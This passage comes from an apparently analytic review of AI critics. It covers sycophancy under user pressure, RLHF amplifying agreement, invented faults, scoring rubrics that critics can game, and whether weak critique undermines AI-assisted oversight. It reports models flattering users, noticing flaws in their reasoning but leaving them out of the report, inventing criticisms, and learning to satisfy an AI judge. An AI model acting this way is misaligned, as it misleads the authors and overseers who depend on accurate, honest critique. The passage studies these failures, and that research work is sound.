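Pressure can also build up over a conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user push back through five exchanges with each of eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models gave in or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. The researchers had favored scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, failed, so failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversations. But a test that collects only one critique would miss most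 failures of this kind.

A critic may also become more lenient without any pressure from the author. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), an AI system for open mathematical problems, a critic that had seen earlier versions of one proof accepted seven versions of it. A fresh critic rejected all seven, and human referees later judged the proof incomplete. Familiarity with the argument could explain these acceptances just as well as a tendency to please.

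### Training on human approval

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on human approval. People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the language model will learn to agree.

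Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 of these comparisons and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though people also tended to prefer truthful replies. They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a convincing reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Training Claude 2 with this reward model made its feedback more sycophantic.

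*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when such training makes a model agree more. In this analysis, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's reward and *β* is how strongly the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and the reward for endorsing it is always 1 higher than for correcting it. With *β* = 1, the share of endorsements rises to 0.3*e* / (0.3*e* + 0.7), or 54%. With *β* = 2, it reaches 76%. If corrections earned the higher reward, the share would fall. If the model never endorsed the belief before training, the share would stay at zero.

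In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. Users in a small trial had liked the new version. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

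Other results suggest that approval is only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected replies in three datasets. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this gap was often largest where the user was right. For false claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in one dataset and −2.3 in another, so it depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to do.

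Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to imitate text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Sharma and colleagues had also noticed that Claude 2 was sycophantic before preference training.

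These findings are compatible if preference training amplifies a tendency that models pick up earlier. Human approval could also influence that earlier stage, because developers often take their example answers from existing models, which may have learned from human ratings. None of the tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* involved critiques of a user's work, so they may not show where agreeableness in such critiques comes from.

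### Supervisors who avoid failing trainees

Human critics also soften their judgments. *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* (Scarff, Bearman and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who supervise trainee dermatologists. It addresses the problem that supervisors may feel unable to say what they think and so pass someone who should fail. *Exploring trainer and trainee emotional talk in narratives about workplace-based feedback processes* describes a trainer who was plainly disappointed by a trainee's discussion of heart failure but rated it satisfactory and joked that it was "alright for someone who wants to be a surgeon".

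*Faculty perspectives on factors influencing the passing of underperforming health profession students* reports a survey of 33 teachers in Pakistan, 84.8% of whom said that weak students still passed. Of the reasons they gave, social pressure (27.3%) and pity (12.1%) resemble agreeableness, but the most common, uncertainty within the institution (39.4%), does not. Rudland and Rennie (2022), in *Failure to fail*, discuss a study in which junior staff gave fewer low evaluations than senior staff, and low evaluations became rarer over 15 years. They point out that better teaching could explain part of the decline.

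The disappointed trainer had noticed the problem but left it out of the rating. Some AI critics may do the same. Models tested in *MMPCBench* often identified flaws while reasoning but didn't report them. Such a critic needs an incentive to report what it finds, while one that never noticed the flaw needs to get better at finding errors.

### The case for encouragement

An author who feels attacked may ignore a correct criticism. In Wu and Schunn's study, high-school students agreed more readily with criticism that came with praise, though Nelson and Schunn found no significant direct link between softening a criticism and whether writers revised.

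*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects of feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the effects were negative. Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback directs attention and works less well as attention moves from the task to the self. Praise such as "You're a gifted researcher" and criticism such as "You're a careless researcher" could both move attention to the self. In a later summary, they add that news of success and news of failure did not differ in their average effect. This is evidence against both flattery and harshness as general policies, though an average could hide people who respond well to one and badly to the other.

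Encouragement can be truthful. E could begin with accurate praise, "Random assignment and a placebo group make this a good design", and then explain what is wrong with the third sentence. The authors would learn what to keep, and an editor would still get the same criticism.

Scales that reward a warm tone can still reward agreeableness. Chakroun and colleagues' checklist gives credit for balancing strengths with weaknesses and for avoiding a judgmental style, so a critic could earn both credits by inventing a strength. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge that rewarded values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge's criteria de-emphasized those values. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025)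 found this drop in reliability even though its instructions for making replies warmer were to leave every fact unchanged.

Pulipaka and colleagues' experiments suggest that accuracy and warmth can be separated. A prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to acknowledge the user's feelings properly from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth brought sycophancy down to 24.9% with almost no failures of warmth. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere. A scale can safely reward courtesy if it reports it as a separate score, because in a combined total a critic can make up for missing an error by being polite.

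### Overcorrection

A critic that is trying to be tough may invent faults. Liang and colleagues also tested the effect of notes from users harmed by earlier feedback that was too soft, such as a student who failed an exam after empty reassurance. Without these notes, none of the five Claude models reported flaws in more than 4% of 40 sound arguments. With them, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60.5% and Sonnet 5 in 64.5%. All five models also marked down fully correct olympiad proofs.

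Suppose an editor gives such a critic 100 arguments, of which 80 are sound. At Opus 4.7's rate, it would invent flaws in about 48 of the sound ones. Even if it also caught all 20 flawed arguments, 71% of the arguments it objected to would be sound. This critic is still agreeable in a sense, because it gives users the criticism they seem to want, whether or not the work deserves it.

Invented faults do damage when authors believe them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* describes a case in which an AI reviewer rejected 17, the correct answer to a geometry problem, with a confident argument about circles. The AI author then changed the answer to 7. This can happen even when nobody asks the reviewer to be harsh, but asking for more scrutiny can make false flags more common, as Zubeldia and colleagues' 471-word prompt did.

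Training against sycophancy can also go too far and make models resist valid corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes models trained on examples of resisting the user. When these models gave a wrong answer and the user suggested the right one, they accepted it only 27% to 47% of the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that several methods have this trade-off, perhaps because yielding to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the model. An AI reviewer trained this way might stand by an objection both when the author merely protests and when the author points to the page that answers it. Researchers therefore need to test critics with sound work and correct rebuttals as well as with planted errors and empty protests.

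## Whether the scores measure quality

Critique C is false, but it points to the right sentence and can get full marks on QuAL and on RevUtil's scales for grounding and actionability. Raters could agree on all of these scores without knowing whether the authors should act on C.

In social science, a measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, for instance when two raters score the same critique alike, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that researchers have mostly tested whether AI judges are reliable and paid much less attention to whether they are valid. Reliability alone is easy to achieve, since two people who count the words in a critique will get the same number.

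### How closely raters agree

Agreement on critique scores varies widely. In *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026) scored about 16,000 conference reviews with the model that Sadallah and colleagues had trained on RevUtil. They report a kappa between the model and human raters of 0.51 for actionability and 0.53 for grounding. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had graduate students judge whether points in reviews were misinformed, meaning either a weakness with a false premise or a question the paper already answers. In *TADDLE*, Duan and Li (2026) had experts judge whether AI-written reviews were deficient. The table compares these figures with those of Yang and colleagues, who tested how well two models could tell whether a weakness came with a reason.

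| Judgment | Between people | Between people and a model |
|---|---|---|
| How actionable a comment is | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| How grounded and specific it is | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Whether a weakness comes with a reason | – | 0.31 (Gemma), 0.73 (Qwen) |
| How misinformed a point is | 0.49 | 0.26 to 0.38 |
| Whether an AI-written review is deficient | 0.64 | – |

All the figures are kappas except the 0.49, which is the median Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic, across five groups of three raters. On grounding, the RevUtil model's scores agreed with people's scores more closely than people's scores agreed with each other. This can happen when a model learns its raters' average habits, and it doesn't make the model's scores more accurate.

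A kappa of about 0.5 matters more when comparing two critiques than when comparing averages over many papers. Suppose a model and a person score comments from 1 to 5, with the same average and a standard deviation of one level each. The weighted kappa used for RevUtil penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a value of 0.5 means that their scores for a single comment typically differ by about one level. If those differences are random, the average for a critique with ten comments is off by about 0.3, and the gap between two such critiques by about 0.45, so a lead of 0.3 could easily be noise. Over 100 papers, the error in the gap shrinks to about 0.045, and the same lead would be clear.

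Errors that favor one critic don't shrink as the sample grows. In the main analysis by Yang and colleagues, Gemma labeled its own reviews. On 150 weaknesses, Gemma's labels for whether the point came with a reason matched human labels 65% of the time, and Qwen's matched 89%. If Gemma was 12 points more likely to label a point as having a reason when the phrasing was its own rather than a person's, whether or not a reason was there, that alone would produce its 12-point lead over human reviewers in giving reasons. The sample of 11,560 papers can't rule this out, so the repeat analysis with Qwen as the labeler is better evidence than a larger sample would be.

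Random mislabeling can also hide a real difference. If a model detects a reason in 70% of the points that have one and in 30% of the points that don't, a true gap of 12 percentage points will appear as a gap of about 5. A low kappa is therefore a reason to distrust a small gap between critics, but it doesn't show whether the true gap is larger or smaller.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

People and AI judges can agree because they make the same mistake. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomized trial with ten reviews, each in its original form and in a longer version with no added content. Evaluators tended to rate the longer versions higher. AI judges can share this bias. The GPT-4o judge in Xu and colleagues' experiment also favored padded reviews.

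People overrate long reviews, which weakens the usual argument that an automatic score is valid because it correlates with human ratings. Kuznetsov and colleagues combine six measurements into one score for a review: its length, its number of points, its requests to the authors, its explicit references to parts of the paper, and the RevUtil model's ratings for actionability and grounding. On 100 reviews, the combined score had a correlation of 0.6 with one set of human ratings and between 0.5 and 0.8 with another. Some of that correlation could arise because both the score and the human ratings tend to rise with length. All six measurements can also be calculated without reading the paper, so a reviewer who invented every criticism could still score well.

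Chehbouni and colleagues argue more generally that a correlation with human judgments supports an AI judge only if the human judgments measure the right thing, and that researchers often leave the criterion vague. Three studies tested AI judges against the same human ratings of how fluent summaries were. The judge was given the human raters' definition of fluency in one study, a new definition in another and no definition in the third. Models also tend to mix criteria, such as fluency and relevance, so a judge asked to rate how well grounded a critique is may partly be rating how well it reads.

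Bias towards length is easy to test for. *WarrantScore* (2026) pairs 1,000 reviews with longer versions that have nearly the same content. A measure of content should give both versions about the same score.

### Scoring whether a criticism is true

To measure correctness, someone has to compare the critique with the work. Ryu and colleagues did this for 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours checking the points and found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. Human critics therefore make false criticisms often enough that a fair test of an AI critic has to compare its error rate with theirs.

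The students had trouble scoring criticisms that were partly right. Suppose a critic of the drug trial writes, "Both groups leave out their dropouts, so the comparison is unfair." The comparison is unfair, but the report counts everyone on placebo. One rater might accept the comment for its conclusion and another reject it for its mistake. Ryu and colleagues therefore split such arguments into premises, including any that the critic left unstated:

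1. The drug group's result leaves out dropouts. (True)
2. The placebo group's result leaves out dropouts. (False)
3. Leaving out dropouts makes a comparison unfair. (True, but unstated)

A language model drafts the premises and translates them into formal logic, and a separate program checks that they imply the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again. Another check compares the result with what the reviewer wrote. Raters then score each premise from 1 to 5. Under the stricter of two rules, one false premise makes the whole argument misinformed. The other rule averages the scores but ignores trivially true premises. If the first premise here scores 5, the second scores 1 and the third counts as trivial, the average is 3. An author might prefer the average because the comment still leads to the right problem, but an editor who repeated the claim about the placebo group in a decision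 letter would want the stricter rule.

Splitting the arguments made AI judges much more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 for spotting misinformed arguments rose from 0.14 to 0.47. Across all types of point, eight models had F1 scores between 0.38 and 0.48. That is better than the score of about 0.30 from calling every point misinformed, but too low for an editor to safely let the models delete comments. They did worst on claims without reasons, partly because many of those were matters of opinion. Newer models have replaced all eight and may do better.

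This measure would catch C, whose premise is false. It would give A full marks, because its request for more detail contains nothing false. The measure covers weaknesses and questions but not praise, so it would not score F, which praises the decision to count only the patients who finished. It also can't penalize a critic for missing a flaw.

Duan and Li argue that comparing the critique with the paper matters even more for AI critics. A human reviewer who hasn't read the paper usually writes something short or evasive, while a model that has misread it can write a long, polished review full of invented specifics. One of their examples is a review that faults a paper for not extending its method to a certain kind of problem, although the appendix has a section on it. Experts judged 28 of the 90 AI-written reviews in their test set deficient. One detector that relied on surface features such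 as length and sentiment passed all 90, so it was right 69% of the time but caught none of the deficient reviews. Duan and Li's own system, which checks claims against the paper, was right 90% of the time and caught 75% of them. The researchers made many of the deficient reviews by telling models to review badly, for example by misreading trends in figures, so accidental errors may be harder to catch.

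### Human reviews as a standard

Many researchers measure how closely an AI review resembles human reviews of the same paper, which is less work than checking its claims. This makes sense only if the human reviews are good, which the standard tools for judging them don't establish. The best known of these tools is the Review Quality Instrument, which Susan van Rooyen, Nick Black and Fiona Godlee published in 1999. A rater scores a review from 1 to 5 on whether it discusses the paper's importance, originality, method, presentation and interpretation, and on whether its comments are constructive and backed by evidence.

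*A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* notes as a limitation that the instrument records whether a reviewer addressed a topic, but not whether the reviewer was right about it. E would get the lowest mark for importance, originality and presentation because it mentions none of them. A reviewer who wrote a confident but mistaken paragraph on all five aspects could score far higher. Raters must also decide what counts as discussing something "extensively". In *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, two editors rated reports for two journals without formally discussing how to use the instrument. They agreed on criteria for each score only before rating reports for a third journal. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* found 24 such tools in biomedical research,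 none of which came with a definition of quality.

Human reviews are also very uneven, so an AI critique that resembles one is not necessarily good. Kuznetsov and colleagues found no consistent decline in the median score of conference reviews since 2018, despite widespread complaints. The highest-scoring review ran to ten pages, and the submission's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. The lowest-scoring review reads, in full, "I will add it tomorrow", and came with a rating just above the acceptance threshold.

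*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured how incomplete and inconsistent human reviews are as a standard. It sorted reviewers' comments on 3,900 conference papers into 23 topics. A single reviewer covered 5.1 topics on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. A similarity measure would give an AI critic no credit for a sound point on any of the 14 or so topics the reviewers didn't cover. Reviewers also contradicted each other, and in more than 13% of papers their highest and lowest overall scores were at least four points apart.

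The researchers then compared the old approach with their own. ROUGE-L, a common similarity measure, is based on how many words two texts share in the same order. The researchers' new scores, from 1 to 5, use the human comments that remained after a language model removed duplicates and apparent errors. When a reviewer and an author disagreed, the model used the meta-review, a summary in which a senior committee member explains the committee's decision, to judge who was right.

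| Reviewer | ROUGE-L | Correctness | Thoroughness | Topics covered, as a share of all human reviewers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 17.5 | 3.55 | 2.37 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.5 | 3.91 | 3.01 | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 3.69 | 2.53 | 68% |
| CycleReviewer-8B | 18.8 | 3.39 | 2.23 | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4 | 3.24 | 2.15 | 62% |

ROUGE-L ranks two small models above the human reviewer and ranks GPT-5.2 last. The new scores nearly reverse this order. CycleReviewer was trained on human reviews, so it would have learned their wording whether or not it learned to find the same faults.

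"Correctness" here still means agreement with people. An AI judge compares the AI review with the human comments that survived the filter, but only on topics that both discuss. A true criticism on one of those topics could lower the score if no reviewer made it. The filter also makes mistakes. When doctoral students checked 50 papers, they agreed with 81% of its decisions about conflicts between reviewers and 67% of its decisions about conflicts between reviewers and authors. For rejected papers, agreement on conflicts with authors was 50%. A negative meta-review often doesn't explain who was right about a particular point. Deng and colleagues report that in 76% of papers, at least one reviewer was wrong in a conflict with the authors, but with labels this unreliable the true figure could be quite different.

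The researchers didn't need a human standard for their clearest evidence of false critique. They gave the models only the text of each paper, yet every model sometimes commented on figures it hadn't seen. This happened less than once in 20 papers.

### When the judge is related to the critic

GPT-5-Mini, the AI judge in this comparison, ranked GPT-5.2 first among the 18 AI reviewers and itself second. Both are strong models and may have deserved those ranks, but AI judges are known to favor output from related models, and the scores alone can't show whether that bias affected the ranking.

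Researchers can test whether a judge favors models from its own family by changing the judge. If a judge model from another company, or people who don't know which model wrote which review, produce the same ranking, family preference is unlikely to explain it. *ProReviewer* guards against this preference by averaging scores from three judges, none of which is the base model for any system it tests. Judges from different companies can still share a bias toward longer or more polished reviews.

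### Turning a rubric into a reward

A measure may stop working once critics aim for a high score. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn that people could game their score and each of its parts. Yang and colleagues' expert-style prompt was enough to make Gemma give far more reasons while barely changing what it criticized. Training on a score has a stronger effect than a prompt because it rewards whatever raises the score over thousands of attempts.

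Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to write critiques that authors can act on. The method has four steps:

1. **Collect examples.** They matched about 40,000 criticisms from conference reviews with the authors' replies. GPT-5.4 rewrote each as a diagnosis and a plan for revision, using the reply as a clue to what would fix the problem.
2. **Imitate.** The model learned to reproduce 90% of these examples.
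3. **Write rubrics.** For each remaining example, GPT-5.4 compared good answers with the model's own attempts and wrote a rubric for that particular paper and weakness. Some requirements are absolute and others carry weights.
4. **Reward.** The model wrote eight answers to each prompt. An answer that broke an absolute requirement earned nothing, and the others earned their weighted score, with GPT-5.4 judging the content. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

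A rubric for the dropout problem in the drug trial might give two points for mentioning the 40 patients, two for requesting results for all 100, and one for saying where to report those results. E would score 4/5, or 0.8. B would score 0, even if its suggestion of a larger trial is sensible.

The rubrics seem to have improved the model's critiques. In GPT-5.4's ratings, actionability rose from 65.2 after imitation alone to 77.6 after training with the rubrics, and the technical accuracy of the diagnoses rose from 62.1 to 68.5. A single general rubric for all papers scored 64.1 on actionability, slightly worse than no reward. The researchers list specificity among the improvements, but an automatic measure of how specific the diagnoses were fell from 0.96 to 0.57 during the rubric training. The model also made fewer claims per answer, which may explain part of the fall.

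GPT-5.4 had rewritten the examples, written the rubrics, scored the answers during training and rated the results. The new model may have become a better critic, or it may have learned to write what GPT-5.4 rates highly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this risk and had people compare 200 of the new model's answers with those of other systems. Against GPT-5.1, people preferred the new model 56.3% of the time for how actionable its suggestions were, counting ties as half, and 51.3% of the time for technical accuracy. With 200 comparisons, chance can move these figures by up to seven points either way, so neither is clear evidence of a lead. People showed a clearer preference for the new model over earlier specialized systems.

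These human comparisons test the finished model against its rivals. To show that the rubrics improved it, people would have to compare the versions from before and after step 4, but only GPT-5.4 has rated those. The most convincing check would give both versions papers with planted errors, along with clean copies, and count the errors each version finds and the false ones it reports, without using GPT-5.4. Researchers could then have authors revise papers by following each version's suggestions and see which set has fewer of the original problems left.

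Ma and colleagues ran some tests that bear on this. On 175 cases from newer papers, 28% of the model's answers contained a technical error and 6.3% contained a severe one, the lowest rate of severe errors among the systems tested. They also told the model to look for 360 weaknesses that the papers did not have. It correctly reported nothing in 78.3% of cases and invented a weakness in the rest, about 78 cases. None of its training examples showed it when to report nothing. The examples also covered only problems that authors could fix, so the model had no practice at recognizing a paper that no revision can save. If few of the 40 dropouts improved, no revision can save the drug trial's conclusion.

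*ProReviewer* comes closer to the planted-error check. Its model also learned from an AI judge's scores, for technical depth and grounding. Its final reviews mentioned 27% of the planted reasoning errors, compared with 21% for the strongest rival. Human auditors found that the notes its reviews cite as evidence supported 98.3% of the review points, but only 87.2% of the notes were faithful to the paper under review. A grounding score based only on whether each point cited a supporting note would have missed the 12.8% of notes that were unfaithful. As with Ma and colleagues' model, the comparison with rivals doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

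### What each measure needs and misses

A developer who trains a critic on one of these measures should test the critic on another measure that it can't satisfy in the same way, for example by adding clean copies to a detection test.

| Measure | What it needs | What it misses | How to score well without quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAL and EFeCT | A human rater or AI judge | Whether the comment is true or important | Include every element on the list |
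| Review Quality Instrument | A human rater | Whether the comments are accurate | Write at length on every topic |
| RevUtil's grounding and actionability scores | A human rater or AI judge | Whether the problem is real and the fix would work | Name a figure and request a definite change to it |
| Shared information | A second critique by a person, and a language model | Flaws that only one critic found | Repeat limitations that the authors admit |
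| Detection rate | A known error | False flags, and errors unlike the planted ones | Flag everything |
| False-flag rate | A clean copy, and someone to check each flag | Errors that the critic never reports | Report only the most obvious errors |
| Argument depth | A human rater or AI judge | Whether the reasons are sound and the point matters | Attach reasons and exceptions to trivial points |
| Uptake | A later revision or reply | Criticism that is difficult or unwelcome | Request easy changes |
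| Errors missed after a cue such as "I wrote this" | A known error, and repeated requests | Errors that the critic misses with or without the cue | Be equally lenient with everyone |
| Ryu and colleagues' test for misinformed points | The paper, and a human rater or AI judge | Importance, and flaws that the critic leaves out | Make only safe points |
| Similarity to human reviews | Human reviews of the same work | Correct points that no person made | Imitate the wording of typical reviews |
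| Deng and colleagues' correctness score | Human reviews, authors' replies, meta-reviews and an AI judge | Correct points that no person made | Repeat common human criticisms |
| Ma and colleagues' rubric reward | An AI judge and reference critiques | Anything absent from the rubric | Meet each requirement with a plausible plan that wouldn't work |

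## Whether weak critique undermines oversight

The case that weak critique undermines AI-assisted oversight rests on four premises:

1. The overseer can't check the work alone.
2. The overseer's verdict therefore leans on the critique.
3. Generic or agreeable critique leaves serious errors unmentioned.
4. The overseer reads the lack of serious criticism as evidence that the work is sound.

If all four are true, overseers will accept flawed work with more confidence than it deserves. Suppose a health official who knows little statistics has to act on the drug-trial report and has only critique A, the polite request for more detail. The official may think nothing is badly wrong, even though the 40 missing dropouts undermine the report's conclusion.

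### Whether overseers can check the work alone

Researchers often test AI critiques on work that people could check by themselves. Saunders and colleagues had people list every flaw they could find in short summaries, a task that took up to about ten minutes and that the researchers acknowledge isn't hard. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden. People working alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and people who also saw up to eight critiques by a language model found it 45% of the time. These people could have checked the summaries but still missed most of the hidden flaws. The argument applies equally to overseers like them, so Premise 1 is stronger than it needs to be.

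In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find bugs in AI-written programs. They paid contractors to plant bugs and to check that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience then reviewed the code. They could run it and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

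These models are long out of date, and AI systems have since become better than typical people at other kinds of checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system use web searches to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI system judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual people judged 75.1% correctly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items across several kinds of task. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust could therefore beat the AI by at most 8.9 percentage points. Simply combining their judgments gained 0.4 points.

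Expert overseers cannot answer some questions either. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) sorts ten common criteria for judging papers by whether anyone can establish the right answer when the decision is due. It rates only one as relatively reliable, which is whether a paper reports what it should. Technical soundness is partly checkable, but novelty and significance are not, because they depend on how the field develops and on what counts as an advance. Premise 1 is true of almost everyone for novelty and significance, but it is also hard to say what a correct critique of a paper on these criteria would be.

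### How far verdicts lean on the critique

People who receive AI critiques use them. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, most of the flaws that assisted people reported came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. With assistance, the average rating of model-written summaries also fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, and the share of these summaries in which people found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%.

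The assisted people seem to have been selective about which critiques they accepted. The writers who had hidden the flaws judged 71% of the assisted people's criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted people's. Because assisted people made more criticisms, they made 0.96 valid ones per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted people. The largest increase was in minor criticisms, though major ones also became more common.

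The contractors who worked with CriticGPT were more selective, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though contractors working alone produced even fewer.

This filtering matters because a critic that finds more bugs also tends to invent more. McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable. Their program generates 28 candidate critiques of the same code, each a series of quoted passages with comments, and picks the one with the highest value of

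predicted quality + *c* × number of quoted passages

The predicted quality comes from a reward model trained on contractors' ratings. Raising *c* favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs and contain more false ones. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which setting would help overseers most. The best setting depends on how well the overseer can recognize a false bug, so one that suits an experienced programmer could overwhelm a beginner.

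They also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a reviewer who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The comparison probably makes CriticGPT look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to. Nobody knew the correct ratings, so a persuasive false critique would also count as a success.

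When people know less than the AI, they rely on it more. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-choice questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants guessed, discussed the question with an OpenAI model, and answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. On average, the probability they gave to the model's preferred answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have scored higher by always accepting its answer. They also moved towards the model's answer when it was wrong, but by less.

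The AAAI-26 pilot is the main counterexample. Few of the committee members who responded said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. They were researchers who could read the paper themselves, and every paper had at least two human reviews before the first decision. Biswas and colleagues emphasize that the AI review did not replace anyone. Premise 1 was therefore only partly true, which may be why premise 2 seems largely false there. If a conference kept the AI reviews but dropped some of the human ones, the AI reviews could have much more influence.

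### What weak critique leaves out

Premise 3 is true almost by definition for a critic that writes the same remarks about every work. More often, a critic discusses the right passage and still misses the error. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in language models' critiques of mathematical solutions, which tended to repeat each step's reasoning and then declare it correct. To build better training examples, the researchers had a larger model critique each step twice, with the second critique taking a different approach or questioning the first. Of the 4,100 wrong steps in the dataset, the first critique had accepted 565, or about one in seven. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers discarded any solution in which the second critique also misjudged a step.

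Strong critics also miss serious problems. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey preferred AI reviews to human ones for identifying technical errors, even though the AI reviews stressed minor issues. They also rated AI reviews 0.61 points higher for raising points the respondents hadn't considered. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human reviewer would likely have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. In written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that AI reviews were poor at judging novelty, significance and impact.

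Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered versions of papers from the previous year's conference, each with one planted error. The full system detected 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for the same model given a single prompt. It did worst on errors about a paper's significance, such as its place in earlier research, catching 44.8% of 154. The stage that assesses significance had caught 53.3% of the same 154. At least 13 errors found at that stage were therefore missing from the final reviews, so an overseer reading those reviews would not see them.

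Saunders and colleagues looked for a similar gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it can explain. They had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and they kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and they kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the estimates lead to better choices than the critiques, the model can detect flaws that it doesn't explain.

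For summaries, the estimates did lead to better choices, and the gap was about the same for large and small models. The gap also appeared in a logic puzzle but reversed for addition and reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues caution that a model might also guess from a careless writer's style that a summary has a flaw, without knowing what the flaw is. Even so, a critic may leave out a serious error because it can't explain the error, and training it to be less agreeable wouldn't help with that.

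### What a critic's silence is worth

Premise 4 describes a reasonable habit, because silence from a competent critic is evidence that a work is sound. A critique counts as silent if it contains no serious objection, however many minor ones it makes. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the critic objects to flawed works and how often it objects to sound ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 works contain a serious flaw, and a critic objects to 70% of the flawed works and 10% of the sound ones.

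| | Flawed works | Sound works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic objects | 210 | 70 | 280 |
| Critic is silent | 90 | 630 | 720 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 720 works on which the critic is silent, 90 are flawed, so the chance of a flaw after silence is 90/720, or 12.5%. The general formula is

P(flaw given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

where *p* is the share of works that are flawed, *d* is the share of flawed works the critic objects to, and *s* is the share of sound works it objects to. The last of these is not the false-flag rate, which here is 70/280, or 25%.

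A second critic approves everything, so both *d* and *s* are zero. Its approval leaves the chance of a flaw at 30%, the same as before the critique. An overseer who mistakes this critic for the first will believe the chance is 12.5%. If the overseer accepts all 1,000 works, they will expect about 125 to be flawed, but 300 will be.

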